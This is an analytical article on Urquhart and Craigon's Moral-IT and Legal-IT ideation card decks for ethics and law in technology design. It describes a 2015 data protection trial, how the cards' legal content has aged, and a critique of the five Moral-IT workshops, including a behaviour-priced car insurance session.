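# The Moral-IT and Legal-IT cards of Lachlan Urquhart and Peter Craigon

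## Where the cards came from: the 2015 data protection trial and the Legal-IT deck

The Moral-IT and Legal-IT decks are two sets of printed cards for teams designing information technology, meant for use at an early stage, when a product can still change. Lachlan Urquhart and Peter Craigon made them at the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute in Nottingham and released them in 2018 as free files to print. The Moral-IT deck has fifty-two question cards on ethics, law, privacy and security. The Legal-IT deck explains five European legal instruments in short texts for readers who are not lawyers. Urquhart trained in law and computer science, while Craigon had earlier studied guide dogs at Nottingham's veterinary school.

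Designers use the term "ideation cards" for cards with prompts, questions or constraints on them, which a team draws, sorts and argues over to generate and test ideas. In 1975 the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt published an early example, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cryptic instructions for artists who were stuck. The design firm IDEO published a deck of research methods in 2003.

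Urquhart and Craigon describe their work as ethics by design, which means dealing with ethical questions while a technology is being designed rather than afterwards. Data protection by design is a legal duty with a similar logic. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires organisations to build safeguards for that data into their systems. Earlier work, including Urquhart's own, called this privacy by design. The decks also belong to responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach to research policy in which innovators consider and respond to the effects of their work as they go.

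The cards rest on the premise that designers already regulate people's behaviour through what they build. A digital lock on a film file controls what the buyer can copy, whether or not a legislator has considered the matter. Urquhart and Craigon (2021), in *The Moral-IT Deck*, take this point from several writers, including the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "technology in a true sense is legislation", and Jason Millar, who called engineers "de facto policymakers". If they are right, a programmer who has never read a data protection statute still makes data protection decisions, for instance by choosing whether a device keeps its recordings or uploads them.

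In SCL's *Smart Cities* (2015), an article for technology lawyers, Urquhart and his colleague Ewa Luger explained why companies can't just leave the law to a lawyer. Firms tend to consider regulation late, when they can only alter something they have already built. Urquhart and Luger thought that quoting statutes at designers would not help either, and that designers needed the law in a format they already used.

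### The 2015 trial

In *Playing the Legal Card* (2015), Luger, Urquhart, Tom Rodden and Michael Golembewski tried this out on the GDPR, which the European Commission had proposed in 2012 and legislators were still rewriting. They sent seven UK legal academics open questions about four parts of the draft: notification of data breaches, explicit consent, the right to be forgotten, and privacy by design.

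The experts cared more about accurate warnings of data breaches than fast ones, and they worried that people would stop reading frequent alerts. Many thought the legal idea of informed consent was too fixed for systems that collect data all the time, and one called for attention to control over collection instead. They disagreed about the right to be forgotten. One wanted people to be able to remove their data from a system completely as soon as they withdrew consent, while another feared that crude deletion tools would damage public debate. One expert also warned that the whole enterprise risked turning debates about ethics and law "into mere software design issues". The team wrote some of this disagreement into the cards, so that the text on erasure, for example, hinted at the competing interests as well as giving the rule.

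Of the 35 cards in the finished deck, five covered regulation, ten described systems to design, ten named groups of users, and ten set constraints such as low cost or limited connectivity. Developers supplied the systems and constraints from their own experience. One system card described a tool, for a government department, that would let parents and teachers track truants by location.

Twenty-one designers then took part in four workshops. Eleven had received only basic instruction in data protection, at school, university or work. Three knew the subject from the media, two were barely aware of it and five had a working knowledge. Each group drew its cards blind and laid them face down. It turned over the system card first, the user card after five minutes, the constraints after ten and the two regulation cards after fifteen. It then had fifteen more minutes to rework its design.

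| Group | System | Users | Constraints | Regulation cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always-on wearable health device | Everyone | High level of user control | Right to be forgotten; explicit consent |
| 2 | Wearable cameras for shopping | People aged 65 and over | Limited connectivity; low cost | Data processing; data collection |
| 3 | Car that takes over when it senses bad driving | Ex-offenders or people on probation | Low energy; maximum data | Explicit consent; breach notification |
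| 4 | Health device tied to medical records and a store card | Women of all cultures and faiths | Low cost; minimal distraction | Privacy and processing; breach notification |

Holding back the regulation cards for the first fifteen minutes let the researchers see whether a group was already concerned about protecting users' data. If the subject came up only after the cards were face up, the cards had probably prompted it.

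Groups 1, 2 and 4 started on user protection as soon as they saw their system card, but Group 3, four systems architects and an engineer who were designing the car, did not. When they learned that the drivers would be ex-offenders or people on probation, they assumed that the drivers would hide their movements and reoffend, and they decided to store the data in the car itself to protect the developers. One architect explained that a company that can show it doesn't know where an ex-offender is stays "very much off the hook" when the police call.

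Nobody in the group considered the driver's consent until the consent card was turned face up. Their first answer was to project the information onto the windscreen when the driver sat down, and to treat starting the car as agreement. A few minutes later they saw the weakness. "We've just designed the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions haven't we?" said one of them, and everybody laughed. (Ubicomp, or ubiquitous computing, means computers built into ordinary objects.) The draft law wanted consent that was informed and freely given, and a driver who has to get to work will start the car whatever is on the windscreen. The group also noticed that local storage, which they had chosen to limit liability, could help meet the duties on consent and breaches. Luger and colleagues do not report that the group found a better way to ask for consent.

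Group 1 did better with the same card. Its members had complained that nobody can design for "everyone", so they designed a charm bracelet that each wearer could customise, with each bead standing for one type of data. Clipping on a bead sent that data, so the clip could also serve as explicit consent. The group had already come up with this feature in response to the user card, and the legal card led them to a second use for it.

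The strongest pattern across the workshops was a difference between occupations. Participants from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines, wanted to begin with the user, while systems architects and programmers saw data protection as somebody else's job. A systems architect in Group 4 said that "you always think of regulation as an afterthought", to be dealt with once the system did what he wanted. But he also defended regulation as a way to save users from their own bad decisions, as seat belt laws do, and worried that husbands might use his group's health device to control their wives. So his remark is better evidence that he left regulation until late in his work than that he was indifferent to the people affected.

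At the end, each group ranked its cards by importance, and all four groups placed the regulation cards just below the system and user cards. This result is weaker than it sounds, because there were only four suits and the regulation cards ranked above only the constraint cards. The participants had also just spent half their time with the regulation cards on the table.

The order of the cards does not fully isolate their effect either. The researchers had asked everyone beforehand what they knew about data protection, which may have prompted some of them to think about it. No group did the exercise without legal cards, so Group 3 might have raised the issue of consent in the last fifteen minutes even without them. Group 3 also differed from the others in its brief as well as its professions, because it was the only group designing for people its members distrusted. The trial gives a believable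 account of how a card can bring up a missing issue, but it doesn't show how often that would happen or whether any of the results would carry over into a working product, since every system in the deck was an exercise.

Participants liked the cards, and all of them reported learning something new about data protection. They thought the cards could be used in teaching and in early design meetings. They also wanted more legal detail. Groups 3 and 4 both had to ask the facilitator exactly when a company must report a breach, and architects in general needed more detail before they would engage. Group 3 would have preferred to work with an outside legal expert, though its members agreed that knowing more early on would help.

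### From one regulation to five instruments

The next deck partly met that request. In Horizon's *New Information Privacy (by Design) Cards* (2016), Urquhart described turning the whole GDPR, whose text the EU institutions had by then negotiated, into five legal suits. Four were for action and covered the designer's responsibilities, the user's rights, the principles of data protection together with consent, and international matters such as sending data to the United States. The fifth gave background, with definitions of terms like "personal data" and "data controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data). The deck kept the system, user and constraint cards.

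Urquhart found the cards hard to write because each had to keep the intent of a legal provision without the jargon, and more detail makes that harder. The 2015 participants had asked for precision, but the cards existed because precise legal text had failed to reach people like them, and no wording fully resolves that conflict.

Urquhart took the new deck to a range of organisations, where interface designers, programmers and business strategists worked through a hypothetical system such as an autonomous vehicle. In the Horizon interview *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies*, he recalled that a follow-up focus group "ended up developing into a clinic", with participants asking about their own legal problems. Large companies had internal advisers for such questions, but small ones did not. The University of Nottingham made the same point on its project page and planned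 further tools for start-ups and small technology firms. The focus group showed demand for legal help, but people there wanted advice on their own cases, which a card can't give. Participants thought the deck was a good entry point that would help them work out which questions to ask.

The Legal-IT deck, made with Craigon, widened the subject from data protection to cybersecurity. Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks* names its five sources:

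- the GDPR of 2016;
- the draft e-Privacy Regulation of 2017, a proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications;
- the Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive of 2016, on the cybersecurity of organisations in certain sectors;
- the Cybercrime Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty;
- the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which deals with offences such as hacking.

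The cards set out the rights, principles, definitions and responsibilities in these texts. In *Towards Moral-IT and Legal-IT by Design*, Horizon announced workshops with both decks for research teams in health, transport, consumer goods and cultural heritage. Urquhart and Craigon's 2021 paper evaluates only the Moral-IT deck, and Horizon's project pages give no findings for the Legal-IT deck. A separate evaluation of the Legal-IT deck may exist, but none has been found. The closest evidence comes from the 2015 trial, which used a different deck with five legal cards on a single draft law.

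### How the printed law has aged

Printed cards are hard to correct when the law changes. Urquhart raised this problem in the interview, before the Legal-IT deck came out, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to check whether it has affected the deck.

The GDPR is still in force, but amendments are planned. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their position on a package of changes on 21 October. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data, ease some duties to inform people, and have organisations report incidents through one national entry point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position, and on 17 November Muna Turki still described the changes as planned in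 netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. Under the Council's version, a card that defines personal data would not need to change, but a card on how to report a breach might.

British users of the deck have the further difficulty that UK law is diverging from the law printed on the cards. The UK, where Urquhart and Craigon made the deck, has had its own GDPR since January 2021, and Addleshaw Goddard's *Data and cyber legislation (recent and forthcoming)* (2026) notes that a 2025 act has amended it, mainly by relaxing requirements.

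The draft e-Privacy Regulation never became law. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) lists it among the proposals the Commission agreed to withdraw on 16 July 2025. The e-Privacy Directive of 2002, which the regulation would have replaced, still governs cookies and similar trackers.

The 2016 NIS Directive is no longer in force either, because Article 44 of its successor, NIS2, repealed it from 18 October 2024. The European Parliament's *Review of the directive on security of network and information systems* records that all member states have had to apply the new rules since that date, but Addleshaw Goddard found in July 2026 that some had still not fully written them into national law. NIS2 covers more sectors than the old directive, so a team that relied on the printed cards could wrongly conclude that cybersecurity law did not apply to it.

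At least two of the Legal-IT deck's five sources are not current law, and a third is about to change. This count covers only the GDPR, the e-Privacy proposal and the NIS Directive.

Urquhart and Craigon concede in their 2021 paper that text is harder to change once it is on a card, and they offer several ways to update the cards. Users can fill in blank cards, put stickers over old text or write on the cards in pen. The makers can issue booster decks, which are small sets of extra cards. They also chose the Moral-IT deck's pictures so that a computer could recognise each card, which lets a related Nottingham project called Cardographer attach digital information to it.

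These remedies suit the Moral-IT deck, the subject of that paper, better than the Legal-IT deck. When a directive changes, a statement of a legal duty needs a sticker, while an open question about whether a technology keeps people's data secure does not. The sticker has to come from somebody who knows that the duty has changed, and most of the designers in the 2015 trial would not have known. With booster decks, the makers do the updating, as they should. For NIS, their work would be easier because the new directive includes a table matching the old provisions to the new ones.

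The 2015 trial accidentally provides a better defence. Group 4 was most alarmed by the draft rule that a company might have to report a breach within 24 hours. One participant called it "quite scary" and saw that the team would have to design for it. The GDPR as adopted allows 72 hours, but the draft rule still got a group of designers thinking about breaches before they had built anything. An outdated card can also prompt that kind of thinking, but a company can't safely rely on it for instructions. The Legal-IT deck, with its definitions and responsibilities, encourages such reliance far more than a deck of questions would.

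Cards for Responsibility (2025), a University of Nottingham website for card decks, offers three decks, including the Moral-IT deck but not the Legal-IT deck. The Legal-IT deck seems to have needed a digital version more.

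## One Moral-IT session step by step: pricing car insurance by behaviour

The Legal-IT deck explains rules, while the Moral-IT deck consists almost entirely of questions. Urquhart and Craigon tried it with five groups. Four were made up of researchers discussing systems they were already developing. The fifth was four people from finance, software and human resources, who discussed car insurance priced by the customer's behaviour. Urquhart and Craigon quote this group choosing and ranking its cards, so readers can follow the method step by step.

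### What is in the deck

The deck copies an ordinary pack of playing cards, with four suits of thirteen. Each card except the aces has a title, a picture and an open question about "your technology".

| Suit | Cards from two to king |
|---|---|
| Security (diamonds) | Identities management; obfuscation; secrecy; trustworthiness; confidentiality; usable security; resilience and low redundancy; data breach management; physical safety; attribution and responsibility; integrity; secure for whom |
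| Ethics (spades) | Legibility and comprehension; user empowerment and negotiability; overt bias and prejudice; autonomy and agency; trust; meaningful transparency; sustainability and e-waste; power asymmetry; fairness and justice; temporality; wellbeing; participation |
| Privacy (hearts) | Limited data collection; international data transfer; spectrum of control rights; transparency rights; lawful processing; data security; taking responsibilities; privacy in public; location privacy; compliance and accountability; special categories of data; privacy virtues |
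| Law (clubs) | Environmental protection; accessibility; consumer protection; rule of law; due process; risk minimisation; liability; proportionality; precautionary principle; duty of care; intellectual property; criminality |

The suits overlap. Data security is a privacy card, for example, and law and ethics each have a card on the environment.

People in earlier studies had often taken such cards for a game, so Urquhart and Craigon made theirs look like one. The playing-card format limited them to fifty-two cards and meant sorting their subjects into four groups. They wrote "technology" instead of "computing" or "systems" so that the deck would suit more kinds of project. The deck also works for card games, though they warn on their website that the backs differ in colour by suit.

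The aces have broader questions, an idea that came from Oblique Strategies. One is "What's the most embarrassing thing about your technology?" and another is about a time a new technology amazed the reader. Each suit also has two blank cards for subjects a group finds missing. Some participants wanted a card on consent, which comes up only within other cards, and some wanted one on the misuse of data. Urquhart and Craigon thought repeated requests for a subject would be a reason to add a card on it.

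People can use the deck without the board by following twelve narrative cards (six different cards, two copies of each). The user describes a technology, thinks of two settings for it, names three stakeholders, looks for new technical approaches that may be riskier than current ones, lists the three biggest risks, and proposes two safeguards and two practical constraints on them. Urquhart and Craigon recommend these cards for teaching, for people working alone and for invented scenarios, but their paper includes no results from using them.

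### Questions instead of a checklist

In their 2020 preprint, Urquhart and Craigon explain that they wanted questions direct enough that a team could not easily dismiss them and open enough to need an explanation. They did not want "an absolute checklist" which a team could complete and then call its design ethical. In the deck that Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute released, many questions start with a part that a team could answer by ticking a box, followed by a part that takes more thought. The overt bias card reads "Does your technology overtly treat one group of people differently? Why?" The location privacy card reads "Does your technology collect the location of users? Why? Does it need to?"

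A few cards are closer to a compliance form. One question on the data breach card is whether the technology can notify users and regulators within 72 hours, and another card is about measures to comply with EU data protection law. Like the Legal-IT deck, these cards can go out of date.

A checklist does have the advantage that somebody looks at every item, whereas a team that picks five Moral-IT cards may never return to the others. Urquhart and Craigon designed the board for repeated use, so that a team could work through its risks one at a time, but the team has to find time for another session.

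The precautionary principle card shows how Urquhart and Craigon turned a legal idea into a question. The principle is to guard against serious harm from a new technology even while its risks remain uncertain. They associated it with European regulation of personal data, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and with environmental law, where it is more prescriptive. They also linked it to responsible research and innovation, since both involve anticipating harm. None of this background is on the card. Its question is whether a team that has appraised the future risks of its technology should still proceed, followed by "Just because you can, should you?"

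That wording would not help a company find out what the law requires, but it prompts a team to consider dropping the product. The board has no separate place for that decision, because its rows go from risks to safeguards to obstacles.

The open wording also lets one card serve as either a risk or a safeguard. Most titles name something desirable, so a team can choose a card because its technology lacks that quality or because the team intends to provide it. In Urquhart and Craigon's example, a team worried about trustworthiness could respond with meaningful transparency, being able to explain to people why the technology acts as it does. Limited data collection was a risk card for a group working on mixed reality and a safeguard for the insurance group. This doesn't work for every card, since it is hard to see how overt bias and prejudice could be a safeguard.

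### Working through the board

The impact assessment board is a short version of the assessments that organisations do on matters such as privacy and the environment. Full assessments can be slow and expensive. Urquhart and Craigon hoped that a quicker process would suit small firms, and that fixed steps would stop people feeling overloaded. In their workshops, which lasted two and a half hours on average, they showed each group a worked example at the start and stayed to guide the discussion.

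A group begins by writing its technology on a sticky note at the top left of the board. The insurance group first had to agree on one, because only two of its members worked for the same organisation and the others had not met before. They chose insurance priced according to the customer's behaviour, and talked mostly about tracking cars.

The main ethical risk goes at the top right. Urquhart and Craigon asked for a single overarching risk to keep the discussion focused, but this group recorded two, discrimination and limits on autonomy.

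Next, the group chooses about five cards that it associates with the main risk. The number is only a guide, and the first workshop used ten. The insurance group considered going through the deck suit by suit but decided to shuffle it and deal the cards out. This meant nobody had to read the whole deck, but whether a card was chosen depended partly on who held it. The group picked out too many cards, so it agreed to choose between similar ones.

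One member proposed the data security card because the insurer would hold "all sorts of movements and locations". A second member suggested location privacy, and the first agreed that it might be more specific. A third imagined a family sharing an insurance plan and somebody asking "what are you doing in this area?", and thought this could be a disaster. A fourth called location privacy "a very strong one", and it replaced data security.

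The data security card is about protecting data from unexpected disclosure and telling users quickly about a breach, so using it means assuming that the company has the data. With the location privacy card, the group could also consider whether the insurer needed to know where its customers were. The drawback of the swap was that none of the five risk cards the group finally chose was specifically about breaches or came from the security suit.

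The group then ranks its cards from the least important on the left to the most important on the right. The insurance group had autonomy at the top until one member argued for bias. A second member replied that these were "two different ways of looking at the same thing". He or she said autonomy was about drivers deciding where to go, and bias was about the organisation deciding what groups of people could do. The first member still thought bias was "in ethical terms the worst". "I think she's trumped us," said the second, and the others gave way. She doesn't explain in the quoted exchange why bias is worse, so a later reader can tell more easily from the final order who prevailed than why.

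The overt bias card may also have been too narrow for this product. Insurance priced by behaviour treats drivers differently on purpose. A harder problem is that a price based on where people drive could unintentionally track their income or ethnicity, and the word "overtly" makes a group less likely to consider that possibility. The fairness and justice card, which the group did not choose, would have covered it better.

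Urquhart and Craigon are inconsistent about whether to assess a risk's likelihood. Their 2021 paper describes the second stage of the assessment as judging both a risk's importance and its likelihood, and the introduction to the deck also mentions likelihood. The 2020 preprint mentions only importance at that stage, and the workshop instructions, which are the same in both versions, call only for a ranking by importance. The eight-step summary of the method in UXP2's *Moral and Legal Decks*, an online catalogue entry for designers, doesn't mention likelihood either.

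A group can consider likelihood while it ranks the cards, but the board has no place to record its judgement. The insurer is certain to charge drivers differently, while a leak of a family's movements might never happen but could do great harm. A single ranking can't show whether a card is low because the harm is small or because it is unlikely.

Below the ranked cards, the group adds notes explaining its choices. It then picks cards as safeguards, or writes its own on sticky notes, and places each directly under the risk it addresses. It annotates these as well. The last row is for legal, organisational, social or technical obstacles to putting the safeguards in place. These are the cards that the insurance group used:

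| Place on the board | Card | Subject of its question |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, ranked 1 | Overt bias and prejudice | Whether the technology openly treats one group differently, and why |
| Risk, ranked 2 | Autonomy and agency | Effects on users' freedom of choice, and any unreasonable limits |
| Risk, ranked 3 | User empowerment and negotiability | How people can keep exercising choice about using the system |
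| Risk, ranked 4 | Privacy in public | Use of information from public spaces, and the rights of those involved |
| Risk, ranked 5 | Location privacy | Whether the technology collects location, why, and whether it needs to |
| Safeguard | Meaningful transparency | Whether the team can explain why the technology acts as it does |
| Safeguard | Duty of care | Reasonable care for people's wellbeing |
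| Safeguard | Consumer protection | Protection from unfair commercial behaviour |
| Safeguard | Taking responsibilities | Systematic assessment of privacy effects, and the safeguards to adopt |
| Safeguard | Limited data collection | Collecting the minimum for a specific purpose and a limited time |
| Obstacle | Resilience and low redundancy | Coping with unforeseen vulnerabilities and keeping up the service |
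| Obstacle | Precautionary principle | Whether to proceed at all, given the future risks |

Urquhart and Craigon list the five safeguards together, without recording which risk each one addressed. Their order may not show this either. Matching safeguards to risks in order would plausibly pair limited data collection with location privacy, but it would also pair consumer protection with user empowerment. The consumer protection card explicitly mentions discrimination and would fit the group's top risk at least as well.

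Limited data collection is an awkward safeguard for this product, because an insurer can't price behaviour without observing it. The insurer might be able to charge by how hard customers brake without storing where they went, and the last question on the location privacy card could lead a team to that idea. It is unknown whether this group got that far. Duty of care and taking responsibilities are vaguer safeguards, and an insurer could agree to both without changing its product. The notes should have made them more concrete, but the only note published with this group's safeguards reads "Make what is perfect more human", with no explanation.

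The obstacles are also hard to interpret. Urquhart and Craigon asked for practical barriers but don't explain why the group used these two cards. One guess is that the precautionary principle was an obstacle because a company that took it seriously might not launch the product.

Each session ended with an open discussion of the process, the cards, the ethical questions and the participants' future work. Shikano, Higo, Mizumachi and colleagues (2024), who have run workshops with the deck in Japan, argue in *ELSI NOTE 37*, a guide from Osaka University, that this kind of discussion matters more than finishing the board. They warn that a completed board gives only one group's view from one angle. They recommend having several groups compare their boards, with each group playing a stakeholder such as a developer or a user. The insurance session had only one board, and nobody was assigned to represent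 the drivers who would pay the most.

### Whose values are in the deck

The objection that such cards favour Western liberal values comes from a debate about value sensitive design, an approach to building human values into technology. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning had listed values that designers should consider. Other researchers questioned how the three had chosen these values, as did Borning himself in a later paper with Michael Muller. One complaint was that the approach prioritised the values of Western liberal democracies, such as privacy, justice and autonomy.

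The same complaint applies to the Moral-IT deck, which has a whole suit on privacy and cards on autonomy and justice. All five of the insurance group's risk cards also fit the description. Urquhart and Craigon accept the criticism of value sensitive design, and say that their own cards reflect their training in computing, technology law and related fields. They reply that the list is neither complete nor absolute. Because the cards contain questions, a group can use them to discuss whether these are the right values, and can reject, replace or refine those values.

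This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the deck imposes values, but a weaker one against the charge that it leaves some out. Ordinary insurance spreads the cost of accidents across many drivers, and pricing by behaviour reduces that sharing. Someone might object to the product on grounds of solidarity, but the deck has no card for that. A group could write one on a blank card, though only if a member had already thought of the objection, and the printed cards exist largely to raise issues nobody has thought of. The participants who asked for cards on consent and data misuse wanted more on subjects the deck already covered.

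The Japanese version helps show how far people rewrite the cards in practice. Shikano and colleagues simplified the wording and commissioned new pictures, because the original pictures did not always match the ideas on the cards. They debated replacing the questions with statements, but kept the questions after students tried the cards in a university class. They also kept the four categories and the card numbers, and printed each value's original English name beside the Japanese. They thought the deck's main limitation was its bias towards information technology and the GDPR, and they too suggested blank cards for whatever was missing.

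## What the five Moral-IT workshops found

The workshops had 20 participants. All were academics except the four in the car insurance group. Urquhart and Craigon recruited the academics through their joint projects.

| Group | People | Technology | Main risk | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things, board 1 | 6 over both boards | Object that stores personal memories | Exposure of sensitive personal data | 10 |
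| Internet of Things, board 2 | | Similar object with cloud services | Users' capacity to consent, which may change | 10 |
| Smart transport | 2 | App for passengers travelling between campuses | What the app collects and shares publicly | 9 |
| Mixed reality | 4 | Platform for attaching digital content to a physical object | Inappropriate sharing, such as bullying | 5 |
| Affective computing | 4 | Camera system that tracks how people interact with games | Whether people understand how it works and what it stores | 15 |
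| Software development | 4 | Insurance priced by behaviour | Discrimination; limits on autonomy | 5 |

The six-member Internet of Things group was designing a physical object connected to the internet. The group filled in two boards, so it seems to have split into two teams. Mixed reality combines digital content with physical things, and affective computing systems detect or respond to emotion.

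Urquhart and Craigon recorded the sessions and analysed the transcripts thematically, labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. They had also made the cards and facilitated the workshops. They mention no outside check on the themes in their paper, and they often write "some groups" or "many participants" without giving a number, so a reader can rarely tell how often something happened.

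### How the groups chose cards

Many participants struggled at first to separate relevant from irrelevant cards, because nearly every card applied to their technology to some extent. Groups commonly dealt out the pack, as the insurance group did, and some then compared cards two at a time until they had an order. Urquhart and Craigon liken this to a bubble sort, a simple computing method that orders a list by comparing neighbouring items and swapping any that are in the wrong order.

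Other groups clustered related cards. The transport pair made one cluster about identity and another about liability, criminality and duty of care, and linked them with the attribution and responsibility card. Urquhart and Craigon argue that clusters gave groups a more nuanced picture of a risk than single cards could. Clustering also let groups avoid choosing between cards. The suggested number was five, but the transport pair kept nine, and the affective computing group kept fifteen and added three ideas of its own. Both groups still had to decide what to deal with first.

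One member of the mixed reality group, going through a handful of cards, called both secrecy and confidentiality "kind of the same thing". Urquhart and Craigon treat this as part of how the group made sense of its technology. The remark could equally mean that the deck has too many cards on one subject.

None of the six boards includes the cards on fairness and justice, power asymmetry or participation. All six also leave out both of the deck's environmental cards, even though some groups were designing physical devices that people will eventually throw away. Horizon's *Privacy, Law & Ethical Cross Cutting Theme update* (2018) had used a question about a technology's environmental effects "from creation to destruction" to illustrate how the cards bring up unexpected implications.

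The instructions may explain part of the gap. At the workshop that Horizon describes, participants had to name an overall risk "particularly in relation to its use of personal data". That workshop may not have been one of the five, because it also used the Legal-IT cards, which the 2021 paper doesn't mention. But if Urquhart and Craigon gave the five groups a similar instruction, that would help explain why most of the main risks were about data. The groups then chose cards to fit those risks. The published list records only the cards that ended up on the boards, so the groups may have discussed the environment and moved on.

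### One card, three readings

Four groups chose the privacy in public card, and Urquhart and Craigon describe how three of them interpreted it. The Internet of Things group thought about consent from families and passers-by who might appear in photographs, video or audio. The insurance group worried that somebody would reuse data about drivers for another purpose. The mixed reality group imagined a person opening a gift in public and setting off private content attached to it, such as a recording of somebody singing.

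Urquhart and Craigon conclude that the cards are flexible enough to suit different technologies, and three examples are enough to support this modest claim. The mixed reality group's reading differs a lot from the printed question, though, because the card is about taking information from public places, while the gift would release private information into a public place. The group found a real problem this way, but a group that reads a card so freely may not also consider the problem the card's makers had in mind.

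### Anchors

Participants repeatedly used reference points, which Urquhart and Craigon call anchors, and many of these came from stories about companies. Participants described responsible behaviour as a bit "Ben and Jerry" and quoted Google's "don't be evil" sarcastically. One member of the affective computing group believed that Amazon's Alexa speaker sends everything to the company, and wondered how Amazon had convinced people that the speaker doesn't record them. "Maybe they just don't bother," said a second, who thought that Amazon, unlike their own team, had no interest in transparency. A third suggested simply promising users ("Honestly. Scout's honour.") that the system stored nothing.

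Urquhart and Craigon call these inappropriate anchors because each is a partial story from a different setting. They regard the cards as appropriate anchors, which tie a discussion to principles that apply more generally. They also say the cards improved communication and mutual understanding.

There is little evidence that the cards anchor a discussion better than anecdotes do. The participants told their company stories during a card workshop, so the cards did not replace the stories. The Alexa story was also more useful than the label suggests. If the first speaker was right about Amazon, users can believe a reassuring but false account of a device, and the group went on to spend much of its time on a similar problem. To show that cards work better, somebody would have to compare sessions with and without them, or trace which design ideas came from which source.

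### Who got to speak

Urquhart and Craigon also report that the cards "levelled the playing field". When a group deals out the pack, nobody holds every card, so each person has something to explain to the others. Participants without training in ethics can still try to answer the questions. Participants could attribute a point to the card rather than to themselves, which made it less daunting to raise.

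Their main illustration is the exchange in which one member of the insurance group "trumped" the others on bias. She won the argument, but the exchange can't show that she would have stayed quiet without the cards. Also, no one in that group is known to have outranked anyone else. The Internet of Things group would have been a better test because its members ranged from postdoctoral researchers to full professors, but they quote nothing from it on this point. Urquhart and Craigon could have used their recordings to count how often each person spoke, but they report no such count.

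*Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023) offers some support from a different deck. It reports five workshops with 21 people at a multinational technology company. Software assigned each question to one participant, who could answer it, pass or open it to everyone. The researchers found that this turn-taking reduced gaps in power, at least temporarily. But this rule is stricter than simply dealing out cards, which still allows a professor to do most of the talking.

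Elsayed-Ali and colleagues also write that earlier work "has been shown" to let everyone in a group take part, whatever their knowledge, expertise or seniority. Their wording is very close to Urquhart and Craigon's description of their own workshops. If they mean Urquhart and Craigon's paper, "shown" is too strong, because nobody measured this effect.

Urquhart and Craigon write that the cards made reflection easier by "deferring responsibility for the judgement" to the card, but in their conclusion they say that the cards require technologists to take responsibility for their design choices. A nervous participant may well need to defer responsibility to the card before taking it on themselves, but a team could also defer it and never take it back.

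### Duties, character and consequences

Philosophers often divide ethical theories into those based on duties, good character (virtue ethics) and consequences. The participants moved between all three, often within minutes, and Urquhart and Craigon call this "intertwined ethics".

A member of the software group wanted to write a machine learning system "from a completely ethical point of view" but saw that somebody else could use it for things the member would object to. The Internet of Things group used the temporality card to discuss what happens to a person's stored memories after death. Its members worried about who would control that person's identity and about a system that showed the dead in a bad light. The affective computing group cared about being seen as honest developers as well as about the effects of its system.

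This is a convincing description of how the groups talked, but the deck probably contributed to the mixing. It has cards on duty of care, privacy virtues and minimising risk, so anyone who works through a shuffled pack will meet all three kinds of consideration in quick succession. Groups without cards might have mixed them just as much, but we can't tell from the workshops.

Urquhart and Craigon also suggest that no single ethical theory may be satisfactory for developing technology. This goes further than the finding, since a consequentialist could accept that developers talk about honesty and legal rules and still hold that these matter because of their effects. The finding does support a practical point about tools, that a deck built on one theory would leave out much of what developers want to discuss.

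### Where each group started

The insurance group began with the law. One member, describing earlier work on ethics, said it went "down from law" to policy and then to particular cases. The group also feared that if its company spent money on behaving ethically, a less careful competitor could undercut it. One participant remarked that being able to do something doesn't mean you should, then added, "There will always be somebody who is willing to do it."

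That remark echoes the question on the precautionary principle card, which this group had placed among its obstacles. The group probably put it there for fear of competitors, since a company that holds back may lose the market to one that doesn't. No card can solve this for a single team, because the cost of holding back depends on what other companies do. Urquhart and Craigon respond that tools like theirs should fit a company's business practices and ideally improve them. This would help where ethical design is also profitable, but the participants were worried about cases where it isn't.

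Urquhart and Craigon contrast this group with the academics, who were under less pressure to make a profit. The contrast is plausible, but it rests on four people from industry. Those four were also discussing a product they had picked at the start of the session, while the academics were discussing their own work.

The affective computing group believed from the start that it was more careful than its field. "Computer vision people are not worried about people being creeped out," one member said. The group had built privacy and user control into its system from the beginning, so it thought its main risk was that users would misunderstand the system and suspect it of misusing their data. Urquhart and Craigon warn that developers who think of themselves as good may fail to see the harm in their own work. The group's board had a cluster of cards on what the system actually does, including confidentiality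 and criminality, but nearly all the discussion Urquhart and Craigon quote is about what people would think it does.

### How to show what a camera keeps

The system used a camera but did not take and store pictures. It picked out only the points it needed to work. A person who sees a lens will reasonably assume it is filming, so the group looked for a way to "decamera the camera".

One member recalled a USB stick, possibly only a design concept, that swelled as it filled with data. The group then considered showing data as a liquid in a container that would fill as the system collected data and empty as the user deleted it. The display could show the liquid being diluted when the system pooled one person's data with other people's.

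Then the group began to doubt the idea. They called the swelling stick "a visual trick" and thought the liquid might be a "parlour trick" as well, because data is not a liquid and combining it with other people's data does not dilute it. Unlike someone pouring out liquid, a company can share data and still keep all of it. It is also sometimes possible to pick a person out of pooled data, while nobody can pick one person's drop out of a diluted liquid. Users who trusted the picture could therefore feel safer than they were.

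One participant asked whether the display should show a representation of what was happening or the process itself. A direct view would be more honest, but few users could follow how a computer vision system works. The group wrote "visualisation" on its board as an obstacle but didn't resolve the question, which arose from its only safeguard card, meaningful transparency.

This is the paper's only detailed example of the cards affecting a technical choice. In the 2020 preprint, Urquhart and Craigon put it under a heading about cards "impacting" technology design. In the published version, they used the more careful "potential impact" but added the stronger claim that such issues "would likely remain unconsidered" without the cards and the board.

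The order of the steps counts against that claim. Groups named their main risk before they picked any cards, and this group's was already about whether people understood the system. The cards may still have prompted the later worry about misleading metaphors, but no one mentions a card at that point in the quoted discussion.

### What the workshops were for

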